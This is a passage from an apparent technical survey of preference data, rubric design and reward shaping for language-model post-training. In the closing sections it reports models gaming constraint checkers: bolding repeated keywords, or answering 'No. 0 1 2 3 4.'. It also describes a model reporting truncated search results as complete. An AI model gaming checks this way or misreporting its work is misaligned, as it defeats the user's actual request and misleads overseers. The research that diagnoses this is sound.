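Two poems that differ in whether they meet the constraint may also differ in other ways. Lambert noticed that his unconstrained poem was also the weaker one, so a reward model could get that pair right by judging quality alone. In other pairs, the constraint might make the preferred poem clumsy, and training could then teach the reward model to score clumsy verse higher. The model might even learn to favor sentences starting with "g" regardless of the prompt. A second prompt could prevent this by asking for a goldfish poem in which no sentence starts with "g". This would reverse the label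 for the same two poems, so the reward model could get both pairs right only by using the prompt.

Such pairs are less useful for matters of taste, because they teach a model to follow explicit instructions, and few people state all their preferences. The owner of the dying dog, for example, would be unlikely to write "avoid jokes".

### Prompts about values

Checking whether an answer meets a constraint can't settle people's disagreements about religion, family or politics. To collect such disagreements, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants had 8,011 conversations with 21 models, writing their own prompts and rating each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about "something important to you or that represents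 your values", and two about something controversial in their community or country.

The instructions steered the topics as intended. When instructed to discuss something controversial, people wrote more prompts about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict. When instructed to discuss values, they wrote more about relationships, religion and looking for work. Without guidance, they asked more about recipes, travel and popular culture. The models people liked best also varied with the topic. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in the controversial conversations but not in the unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse.

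It is less clear how much the steering increased disagreement, because participants rated answers to their own prompts, and ratings of different answers to different questions don't show disagreement. Kirk and colleagues found some groups of prompts with the same meaning, including "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven non-religious people, and preferences still differed within them. They also estimated that the most popular model among US participants would be the top choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others. That figure reflects differences in topic and taste as well as values.

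Meta's Community Alignment dataset fixes this by giving many people the same prompt. The dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The annotators began with prompts from a fixed set. A Llama model drafted 1,146 of these in English, and professional translators translated them into the other languages. The annotators then wrote their own prompts, with the same values guidance as in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, a number that presumably counts translations separately.

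The two kinds of prompt cover different topics. Meta told the Llama model to avoid politics, human rights, health and several other sensitive subjects, so the fixed prompts are about things like travel plans, gift ideas and career advice. The annotators' own prompts could be about politics or religion. *PLURAL* (2026), which describes a later dataset about values, used only the annotators' own prompts when comparing its dataset with Community Alignment, on the grounds that the fixed ones might not contain clear value signals. It left out PRISM partly because PRISM had only nine participants from India and one from Brazil.

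Everyday prompts can expose differences in values, though, if the answers differ. When a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", one person may prefer an answer that draws on faith and another a secular one. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in Meta's five countries, using 60 everyday prompts with answers selected to reflect different values, mainly traditional versus secular values and security versus self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 leading models wrote their own answers to the prompts in English, they nearly always gave secular answers that favoured self-expression. These answers matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

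A value-laden prompt is therefore not enough. Zhang and colleagues showed this by keeping PRISM's opening prompts and changing only the answers. A language model labelled the more traditional answer in each pair as preferred, and the researchers trained a small Llama model on the pairs with SFT and DPO. They then measured how often its new answers were more traditional than its old ones, where 50% means no change:

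| Source of the answers | More traditional after training |
|---|---|
| One model, separate answers | 48.9% |
| PRISM's original 21 models | 56.3% |
| One model, asked for several answers with diverse values | 81.2% |

The same language model chose the preferred answers and judged the result, so the table shows what the trained model could learn, not whether people would like it. It is still strong evidence, because the prompts were identical in all three rows. Meta used the third method for Community Alignment and added one ordinary answer at the first turn. Because the method deliberately makes answers differ, annotators probably disagree more in this dataset than users would about the answers they normally see. That is fine for learning what different people want, but the amount of disagreement in the dataset shouldn't be used to measure how much the public disagrees.

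### Where disagreement comes from

A developer may want to drop a prompt as ambiguous if annotators disagree about it. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested whether the prompt causes the disagreement. They took 720 items from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge them in two formats. In one, annotators rated each answer alone from 1 to 5. In the other, they compared the two answers and said how much better the preferred one was. The same two people judged each item in both formats.

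Overall agreement was similar for the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. Weighted kappa works like the Fleiss' kappa in the NADA study but counts large differences more heavily. But annotators disagreed strongly about different items in each format, and the overlap between the two sets of items was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same annotator's ratings and direct comparison implied the same preference in only 60% of cases.

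Dsouza and Kovatchev used pairs of small language models as annotators and inferred each model's preference from how predictable each answer was to that model. The models agreed with one another more than people did, and the items they disagreed on had little overlap (below 0.07) with the items people disagreed on. A developer who uses language models to find and remove ambiguous prompts would therefore probably remove the wrong ones.

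Dsouza and Kovatchev slightly overstate their result when they conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual items. With two annotators per item, one careless answer can make a clear item look ambiguous or hide a real ambiguity. Nobody repeated the same format, so we can't tell how much of the low overlap came from changing the format and how much from people changing their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where the format stayed the same, agreement after three days was 68.0%, which suggests that changes of mind could explain much of the low overlap. The result is still a good reason not to drop a prompt because two people disagreed about it once.

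Dropping disputed items also makes annotators appear to agree more than they did. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the ambiguous comparisons, kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72. HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.890 was calculated after a similar step, in which NVIDIA kept the three judgements of each sample that agreed best and discarded the sample if even those were far apart. The figure measures agreement in the finished dataset and is weak evidence of how often specialists agree on a new prompt.

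Annotators sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each may answer consistently, so repeating the judgement won't reveal the problem, but asking for a reason might. Annotators gave a reason for 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment, and NVIDIA required a sentence or two for every judgement.

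Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for people who answer inconsistently. In PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points out of 100. Random guesses would mostly cancel out, so the shift in the average suggests that these annotators leaned in one direction. But people can also be inconsistent because they see merit in both answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that removing such judgements discards some information.

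Before buying thousands of comparisons, a developer can check which kind of disagreement a prompt produces. Ten people can judge a sample of pairs twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time. If people change their choices, that suggests the answers are too alike or too hard to judge. If they stick to their choices but disagree with each other, the developer can look at their reasons. If people understood the request differently, the writer can clarify it. If they want different things, the prompt is worth keeping, with a record of who chose what.

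## Making complex tasks checkable

People who disagree about religion or politics can still agree on whether a staff rota works. Here is an invented request for one:

> My shop is open Friday to Sunday, with one person on each shift. The early shift is 8 to 3 and the late shift is 2 to 9. Ana, Ben and Cleo should work two shifts each. Ben can't do Sunday. Only Ana and Ben have keys, so every late shift needs one of them to lock up. Please make the rota a table with a row for each day.

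The owner has left one rule unstated. Nobody can work both shifts on the same day, because the shifts overlap from 2 to 3.

A developer can check an answer in four main ways. From least to most judgment required, they are inspecting the text with a program, comparing the answer with a reference answer, testing whether the output works, and having a model grade it against a rubric. Many tasks need more than one of these checks.

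### What a program can verify

A program can easily confirm that the rota is a table with three rows. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 types of constraint that a short program can check. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each with one or more of these constraints.

| Group | Types | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 6 | Bullet points, a title, highlighted passages, sections, JSON (a data format), or a choice from fixed options |
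| Keywords | 4 | Required words, forbidden words, and how often a word or letter appears |
| Length | 4 | The number of words, sentences or paragraphs, and the first word of a given paragraph |
| Capitals | 3 | All capitals, all lower case, or the number of words in capitals |
| Added content | 2 | A postscript, or placeholders in square brackets |
| Combination | 2 | The request repeated before the answer, or two separate answers |
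| Start and end | 2 | A set closing phrase, or quotation marks around the whole answer |
| Language | 1 | The whole answer in a given language |
| Punctuation | 1 | No commas |

None of these checks verifies that an answer is true or useful. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and limits the answer to 487 words, so the wrong answer "Napoleon" would pass. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, noting that a model can write nonsense and pass as long as it avoids forbidden characters.

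Programs can also reject good answers. If a prompt asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks for bold will make an exact comparison fail. IFEval therefore has a loose score as well as a strict one. For the loose score, it checks eight versions of the answer, with and without the asterisks, the first line and the last line, and the answer passes if any version does. This lets an answer pass when it opens with a line such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass an answer that exceeds its word limit, because deleting a line shortens it. For a training reward, it seems safer to remove only the asterisks.

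Writers who combine constraints at random can produce contradictory prompts, such as a request for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to find illogical prompts and to vary the wording of the rest, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint on 76.9% of IFEval's prompts by the strict score. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models now score close to 100%, and it introduces a benchmark with harder constraints. One of its prompts asks for a poem in which each sentence begins with the last word of the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". The checking program marked this as a failure, though a person might have accepted it.

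### Reference answers and tests

A reference answer suits a question with one correct result, such as how much money the bicycle shop will be down by the end of February if it opens in October. The reference is £1,410, but somebody has to decide whether "about £1,400" is close enough. The writer can settle this by asking for the exact figure, though experts sometimes forget to. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) left ProfBench's chemistry tasks out of its experiments partly because the experts' criteria were inconsistent about numerical precision. A correct final figure can also hide faulty working, so a prompt meant to teach a method may need criteria for the steps.

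Four different rotas satisfy the owner, so comparing the output with any one of them would fail the other three. A program that tests the output can accept all four, because it reads the table, counts each person's shifts and checks whether Ben is working on Sunday. Similarly, a coding test runs the model's function on sample inputs and accepts any implementation that returns the right results.

The writer still has to decide what to test. If she forgets that the Friday shifts overlap, her tests will pass a rota that puts Ben on both. She can also test for something the prompt doesn't require, as in Snorkel's example of the list of names. Running the tests on a correct answer and on several deliberately wrong ones would expose many of these mistakes.

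Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. When they later updated their checking programs, the saved answers to three tasks no longer passed, so this check needs repeating whenever the tests change.

### Adding a model's judgment

In another ComplexIF task, the model plays a social media adviser whose knowledge stops in early 2023, and a user asks what is popular in June 2024. A program can check whether the answer contains an emoji, but a judge has to decide whether the answer makes clear that the adviser's knowledge is out of date.

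Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, divide the work in the same way. Programs check "hard" constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges "soft" constraints on matters such as style and content. The reward is the average of two marks:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}(h + s),$$

where $h$ is 1 if the answer meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the same for the soft ones.

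The researchers started with existing questions and answers, used a language model to identify which constraints each answer already met, and added those constraints to the question. This makes impossible combinations unlikely, since one answer should already satisfy all the constraints. They used a script to set the length limits because language models are bad at counting. The set has about 22,000 prompts, with an average of 6.2 constraints each.

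Before training, Peng and colleagues tested the two kinds of check on pairs of answers. When the worse answer broke only hard constraints, programs picked the better answer 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B did so 31.5% of the time. When it broke only soft constraints, the figures were 13.2% and 48.1%. (Scores can fall below 50% presumably because a tie counted as an error.) They then trained the same model with different rewards:

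| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 68.4 | 63 |
| Programs for hard constraints, soft ones ignored | 74.7 | 59 |
| Model for soft constraints, hard ones ignored | 76.2 | 73 |
| Model for all constraints | 81.7 | 70 |
| Programs for hard constraints, model for soft ones | 84.5 | 72 |

IFEval favours rewards that include programs, because it contains only constraints that programs can check. On CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints, training with the program-only reward made the model worse. About 78% of the constraints in the training prompts were soft, so programs could not check them. When the model judged every constraint, rewards rose faster during training, but the trained model did worse on both tests than one trained with a mixture of programs and model judgements. Peng and colleagues suspect that a judge is easier to exploit than a program.

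An answer can also meet every criterion and still be poor as a whole. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore average a rubric score with an overall score and, where the prompt allows, the share of program checks the answer passes. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well a scoring method picks the better answer, the rubric alone scored 77.0, the overall score alone 80.0, and the two combined 84.7. Adding the program checks raised this to 85.1. The checks helped most on prompts with precise instructions, where the score rose from 68.3 to 71.0.

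### How Surge wrote ComplexConstraints

A model can judge a response only by the criteria someone gives it. Human experts wrote all the criteria for ComplexConstraints, a dataset Surge AI published in June 2026. It has 75 public test prompts and 1,000 training prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria. Business writing accounts for 39% of the training prompts and scheduling for 22%. Some constraints apply only under certain conditions, and others are unstated, such as a shop's rule about overlapping shifts.

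An expert drafted the prompt and a reference answer, and the rubric was then based on that answer. A second expert reviewed the result, and a senior reviewer settled any disagreements.

Before writing criteria, the rubric's author read several models' answers and restated what the user wanted and why. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary.

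A common rule is that each criterion should test one thing, which Surge defines as the smallest thing that means something on its own. In the shop's rota, "names someone for Sunday's late shift" and "that person is Ana" could be separate criteria, but then an answer that wrongly names Ben would still earn half the marks. The single criterion "Ana works Sunday's late shift" avoids this. It also includes the correct answer, which Surge recommends for facts so that the judge doesn't have to work it out.

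The author then tested each criterion on the model that would act as judge. She marked the reference answer herself and checked that the judge's verdict matched hers. If it didn't, she looked for an ambiguity and reworded the criterion. She then edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. For the rota, she could take a correct table and put Ben on both Friday shifts. If the judge's verdict is still that nobody works twice in a day, the criterion isn't working.

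This procedure exposed a problem with a criterion that a poem should avoid alliteration. The judge flagged "his heart" as a violation. After the author specified poetic alliteration, meaning repeated stressed consonant sounds at the start of words, the judge assessed both versions correctly.

One edit shows only that the judge notices one mistake, so several edits of varying subtlety would be a better test. Surge's rules are sensible, but Surge sells this kind of data and didn't test the rules separately, so nobody knows how much each one contributes.

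### Turning criteria into a reward

Mehta and colleagues divide criteria into required ones ($R$), bonuses ($B$) and penalties ($P$). If $s_c$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $c$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{c \in R} s_c \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{c \in B} s_c \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|P|}\sum_{c \in P}(1 - s_c).$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of required criteria, and likewise for the others, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the bonuses and penalties. Missing a bonus or avoiding a penalty leaves the reward unchanged. When Surge trained a model on ComplexConstraints, it made every criterion required, so the reward was the share of criteria met.

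Suppose two models answer the shop owner. Each cell gives the early shift, then the late one:

| Day | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | Ben, Ben | Cleo, Ana |
| Saturday | Cleo, Ana | Ben, Cleo |
| Sunday | Cleo, Ana | Ben, Ana |

A rubric with six criteria gives these marks:

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Every shift has exactly one person | 1 | 1 |
| Ana, Ben and Cleo work two shifts each | 1 | 1 |
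| Ben doesn't work on Sunday | 1 | 0 |
| Ana or Ben works every late shift | 1 | 0 |
| The rota is a table with a row for each day | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody works both shifts on one day (unstated) | 0 | 1 |
| **All-or-nothing score** | **0** | **0** |
| **Partial credit** | **0.83** | **0.67** |

The owner can't use either rota, and all-or-nothing marking gives them the same score. Partial credit ranks A higher, which is reasonable because one swap fixes it (Cleo takes Friday's early shift and Ben takes Saturday's), while B needs at least two. In RL, the difference in scores gives the model something to learn from even when no attempt fully succeeds.

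But partial credit can also rank answers badly. A correct rota written as a sentence would miss only the table criterion and score 0.83, the same as A, even though the owner could use the sentence immediately. If the table were a bonus with $\alpha = 0.1$, A would score 4/5 + 0.1 = 0.9 and the sentence would score 1. Weighting the criteria can also correct the ranking. In the rubrics of Tkachenko and colleagues, a critical criterion counts five times as much as a minor one.

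Without the unstated criterion, A would get full marks under either system. Training would then reward the model for a rota that leaves the shop one person short for an hour.

### How errors add up

If a model meets each of $k$ criteria with probability $q$, and its failures are independent, it meets all of them with probability

$$q^k.$$

If a model meets each of 20 criteria independently with probability $q = 0.95$, it meets all 20 about 36% of the time. Its average partial credit would be 95%, so the same performance can look excellent or poor depending on whether the marking gives partial credit. To meet all 20 criteria 90% of the time, it would have to meet each one about 99.5% of the time. On Surge's public test in June 2026, the best model met every criterion on 40.4% of the tasks.

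Real failures tend to cluster, because some tasks are hard in several ways at once. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on constraints that programs check. On average, the models fully succeeded on 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% of tasks with two, and 12.5% of tasks with three. Every model did better than its $q^k$ estimate, by about 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three.

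Failures seem to cluster more when rubrics are long. On the 24 ComplexIF tasks with 15 to 20 criteria, the models met about 84% of the criteria and met all of them 28.3% of the time. If failures were independent, that second figure would have been less than 10%. Some of the clustering may come from the judges, though, because they marked all of a task's criteria together.

The success rate for individual constraints hardly changed as Xu and colleagues added more. A writer can therefore make a task look much harder just by adding easy criteria.

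The judge's errors also add up. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer to a prompt with 20 criteria gets full marks only 67% of the time. Under partial credit, the same answer would still average 98%.

### How often judges disagree

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues reported how three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B) had marked the same answers to 1,471 tasks. On the criteria that needed a judge, any two of them agreed 92.7% to 94.5% of the time. This sounds high, but every judge passed about 90% of the criteria, so two judges would have agreed about 85% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. For the pair that agreed most, it is roughly

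$$\kappa = \frac{0.945 - 0.85}{1 - 0.85} \approx 0.63.$$

Agreement across the three pairs ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, which is only moderate. Even the closest pair would disagree about one criterion per answer on a rubric of 20.

The judges still ranked the 14 models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97, because their disagreements mostly cancelled out over thousands of criteria. However, the share of tasks a model passed differed by 7.1 percentage points on average between the strictest and most lenient judges. A developer comparing models can therefore rely on the ranking if the judge stays the same.

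Grading errors matter more in training, because RL compares a few answers to the same prompt, and one wrong verdict can reverse their order. Random errors mainly slow learning, but consistent errors are worse because the model can learn to exploit them.

Judges also misapply criteria they have understood. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a judge noted that one answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then preferred that answer for its better explanation. This particular mistake would be prevented if the judge gave a verdict on each criterion and a program added up the marks.

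### Who should write the rubric?

*RubricBench* is also the strongest evidence for having people write rubrics. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, and its annotators wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Zhang and colleagues then had models choose the better answer in each pair, using either these rubrics or ones the models had written themselves. DeepSeek-v3.2 chose correctly 57.8% of the time with its own rubrics and 84.9% with the human ones. All seven judges compared were more accurate with the human rubrics, by 22 to 29 percentage points.

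Some of the model-written rubrics missed the point of the prompt. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric gave credit for asking the user for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3%. Another user wanted code to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The model's rubric required particular programming tools and favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case.

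Using more compute to sample additional model-written rubrics or refine them repeatedly left accuracy about the same. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, two randomly chosen human-written criteria gave 75.4% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for a full model-written rubric. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports a similar weakness in medicine, where models captured some of the broad intent of human rubrics but missed their detailed clinical criteria.

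The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs. In many of these pairs, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, and a superficial rubric is most harmful in such cases.

Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI tried to improve model-written rubrics by testing them on real answers. Their method has a model draft five rubrics and picks the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then looks for gaps, partly by writing bad answers that the rubric might fail to catch, and removes criteria that the weak model passes noticeably more often than the strong one. They compared how these rubrics and experts' rubrics ranked eight models' answers. The average correlation between the rankings, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.36 for a first draft to 0.43 after two rounds.

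That is progress, but the match is still weak. On RubricBench, the refined rubrics picked the better answer 59.8% of the time, even though the researchers left out pairs with nearly equal scores.

Human rubrics have faults too, so a low match with an expert's rubric is sometimes the expert's fault. Tkachenko and colleagues found vague criteria in ProfBench's chemistry tasks, in addition to the inconsistent precision. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the human-written answers didn't score highly on the physicians' own rubrics.

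Model-written rubrics can still be useful for training. When Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small model on their refined rubrics for HealthBench, its score on the physicians' criteria for new prompts rose by 20.5%. They didn't train the same model on the physicians' rubrics, so it isn't clear how much better those would have been. Even so, they recommend that experts review every model-written rubric, which takes much less time than writing one from scratch. For the shop's rota, an expert would help most by noticing the overlapping shifts.

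## Whether training on complex, checkable tasks broadens capability

A shop owner who gets a correct rota has what she asked for. A developer wants more from the same prompt: practice on rotas should also make the model better at planning a house move, or at remembering an instruction from ten messages ago. The argument that it will has three premises:

1. Complex tasks demand general skills, because narrow tricks aren't enough to complete them.
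2. The checks on these tasks reliably reward those skills.
3. The skills carry over to tasks the model hasn't practised.

Surge AI, the company behind ComplexConstraints, argues in a post about training on its data that a model can only succeed at complex tasks by getting better at reasoning about many connected requirements. Surge says this improvement also helps the model on benchmarks it was not trained on. A model can learn to leave out commas, for example, without understanding anything else in the prompt. But if a kitchen's rota must keep anyone with a religious dietary restriction off pork preparation, the model has to work out who the employees are, what each restriction implies and which assignments would break the rule.

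Each premise could be false even if the others are true. A model might complete complex tasks using many narrow tricks. A check might reward something other than the intended skill, or the model might apply the skill to only one kind of prompt.

### The earlier case for variety

Researchers tried to broaden models' capability by training on more kinds of task before anyone made this case for complex tasks. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used SFT to train a 137-billion-parameter Google model on existing datasets rewritten as instructions. They sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters, such as translation and sentiment analysis, and tested each cluster on a model trained only on other clusters. The resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model's prompts included worked examples.

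They also held out three clusters and added the other seven to the training data one at a time. The average score on the held-out tasks rose with every cluster except sentiment analysis and was still rising at the seventh. Replacing the instructions with the bare name of each dataset made the model much worse at new tasks, so it had evidently learned to use instructions as well as to do the tasks. But only the two largest models benefited from the training. Models with eight billion parameters or fewer got worse at held-out tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity.

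*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) describes T0, which after similar training often outperformed models many times its size, and stresses the value of using many different prompts. Super-NaturalInstructions extended the approach to more than 1,600 tasks in 2022. It found that adding tasks improved performance on unseen ones, while adding examples of the same task soon stopped helping.

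All three projects used SFT on mostly short tasks. Their results support training on many kinds of task, but they don't show that a complex task teaches a model more than a simple one.

### Training on ComplexConstraints

Mehta and colleagues used RL to train Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on about 900 ComplexConstraints prompts. GPT-5-mini graded responses on each criterion. On held-out prompts, the share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. A Qwen3 model about 60 times the size met 73.9% without this training.

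Held-out prompts from the same writers are a weak test of breadth, so Surge also used two outside benchmarks: AdvancedIF, the Meta test of instruction following, and MultiChallenge, a test made up of conversations. These are the shares of tasks passed:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, single requests | 34.1% | 40.1% |
| AdvancedIF, instructions from earlier turns | 28.8% | 35.9% |
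| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 22.5% | 34.9% |
| **AdvancedIF overall** | **28.2%** | **36.6%** |
| MultiChallenge, keeping to earlier instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% |
| MultiChallenge, consistency with earlier answers | 33.5% | 44.0% |
| MultiChallenge, using details the user mentioned | 59.5% | 65.3% |
| **MultiChallenge overall** | **41.1%** | **51.2%** |

Every training prompt was a single request, yet the largest gains came in conversations. In one conversation, the user asks for replies of no more than three sentences and, eight turns later, asks for full instructions for photographing the Milky Way. The original model wrote five sentences in all four attempts, and the trained model wrote three. Surge suggests that tracking many requirements in one prompt (the median was 19) takes the same skill as tracking requirements that build up over a conversation. This is plausible, but Surge chose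 its examples from tasks where the original model always failed and the trained one always succeeded. Surge leaves a controlled test of this explanation to future work.

The result comes from one training run by a company that sells such data, and AdvancedIF is less independent than it looks. Surge says in its post that it helped Meta build AdvancedIF, and He and colleagues name Surge in a footnote as their vendor for the prompts and rubrics. Mehta and colleagues call AdvancedIF independently developed, with different rubric authors, but even if different people wrote the two sets, they may have followed similar guidelines. The gain on MultiChallenge is larger, and it is better evidence because other researchers built that test.

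The most important gap is that Surge didn't train the same model on simple prompts. Other kinds of instruction training also produce large gains. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, reports that a stage of instruction-following RL raised MultiChallenge from 31.1 to 55.8 and AdvancedIF from 45.5 to 62.9. Some of the prompts had two to six constraints that programs could check, and a language model wrote both the prompts and the programs from a hand-written pool. The recipe also included conversation practice, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the simple constraints. Outside instruction following, the model's scores changed little, rising from 67.9 to 71.1 in science and slipping from 87.6 to 86.4 in maths.

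### CoreCraft

Surge has also trained a much larger model on tasks that involve taking actions. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop for computer parts, with more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and so on, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. Experts wrote support tasks with a rubric for each. One task is to find all of a product's November orders. The search tool returns at most ten results, and GPT-5.2 got exactly ten, which went back only to 18 November. It reported them as the full list, although a careful employee would have suspected there were more.

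Surge trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 of these tasks. The model went through them once, with 16 attempts at each, and its pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved on three outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel | Making several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service for another shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
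| Toolathlon | 108 long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The gain on Toolathlon is the best evidence of transfer here, because many of its tasks, such as managing servers or marking coursework, have little to do with selling computer parts. The share of tasks the model completed in all three attempts also rose, from 9.3% to 17.6%. The trained model averaged 33.2 turns per task, up from 27.9, so some of the improvement may come from persistence rather than better reasoning. Persistence is also a general skill, but simpler tasks might teach it just as well.

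The paper credits the quality, variety and realism of the simulated shop, but Surge didn't compare it with a cruder version. It lists training with synthetic tasks, simpler rubrics or fewer records as future work. One figure in Surge's post favours detailed rubrics. On another set of long tasks, marking each criterion instead of giving a single pass or fail raised the share of training tasks that produced any learning signal from 16.8% to 82.7%.

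### What IFBench found

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on some constraints helps models follow others. They suspected that models with high IFEval scores had learned its 25 constraint types rather than how to follow constraints in general. They wrote 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and attached them to unpublished WildChat prompts to make IFBench, a 300-prompt benchmark. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50%.

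For training, the IFBench researchers wrote another 29 types of constraint and added IFEval's 25. They attached these to ordinary prompts and used programs to check the answers. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFBench prompts have no more than two. Using more types of constraint also helped, as did using a wider range of numbers in them. A model did worse when the limits it had trained on, such as 20 to 40 sentences, didn't overlap with those in the test.

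According to the paper's tables, this training raised the IFBench score of an earlier checkpoint of TÜLU 3, a model with eight billion parameters, from 25.5 to 44.6. The gain given in the paper's introduction is slightly smaller, from 28.9 to 45.9, but 28.9 is the score of the finished TÜLU 3, not the checkpoint from which the training began.

This is good evidence that the ability to follow constraints carries over to new ones, and some evidence that combining constraints helps. But the model got much worse at ordinary requests. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by 1.1 and 2.3 points. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required certain keywords, six highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The model responded by repeating the keywords in bold.

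Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this with a general reward model. An answer that earned any reward from the programs gained a point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped to 30, leaving only 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained on unseen constraints. The run also used different training settings, but much of the original gain seems to have come from neglecting the request.

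### The reward can decide whether skills transfer

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in newer models. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request well, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4." They then trained small models in five setups on the data released with IFBench. On average, the IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9, but a judge's rating of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

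Their remedy, CALIF, keeps the prompts and programs and changes only the reward. It uses the probability that the starting model would give an answer if it saw the request without the constraints. Let $\ell$ be the average log-probability per token of an answer $y$ on that basis. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them, and these two answers give the values $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. If $v$ is the share of constraints that $y$ meets, and $\ell_0$ is no higher than $\ell_1$, the reward is

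$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1, \end{cases}$$

with no bonus when $v$ is 0. Five bare numbers are an improbable reply to a request for an explanation, so they would earn no bonus. The upper limit is necessary because repetitive text is very probable. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded probability, answers grew to more than three times their original length and filled up with repeated phrases.

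With CALIF, the IFBench score rose to 34.6 and the quality rating stayed at 4.59. Yoon and colleagues found that CALIF also improved transfer to three other sets of instructions, which judges marked against rubrics. Across five setups and nine measures, ordinary training beat the starting model in 14 of 45 comparisons, and CALIF did so in 40. The training prompts were the same, so the reward determined whether training mostly narrowed or mostly broadened the models.

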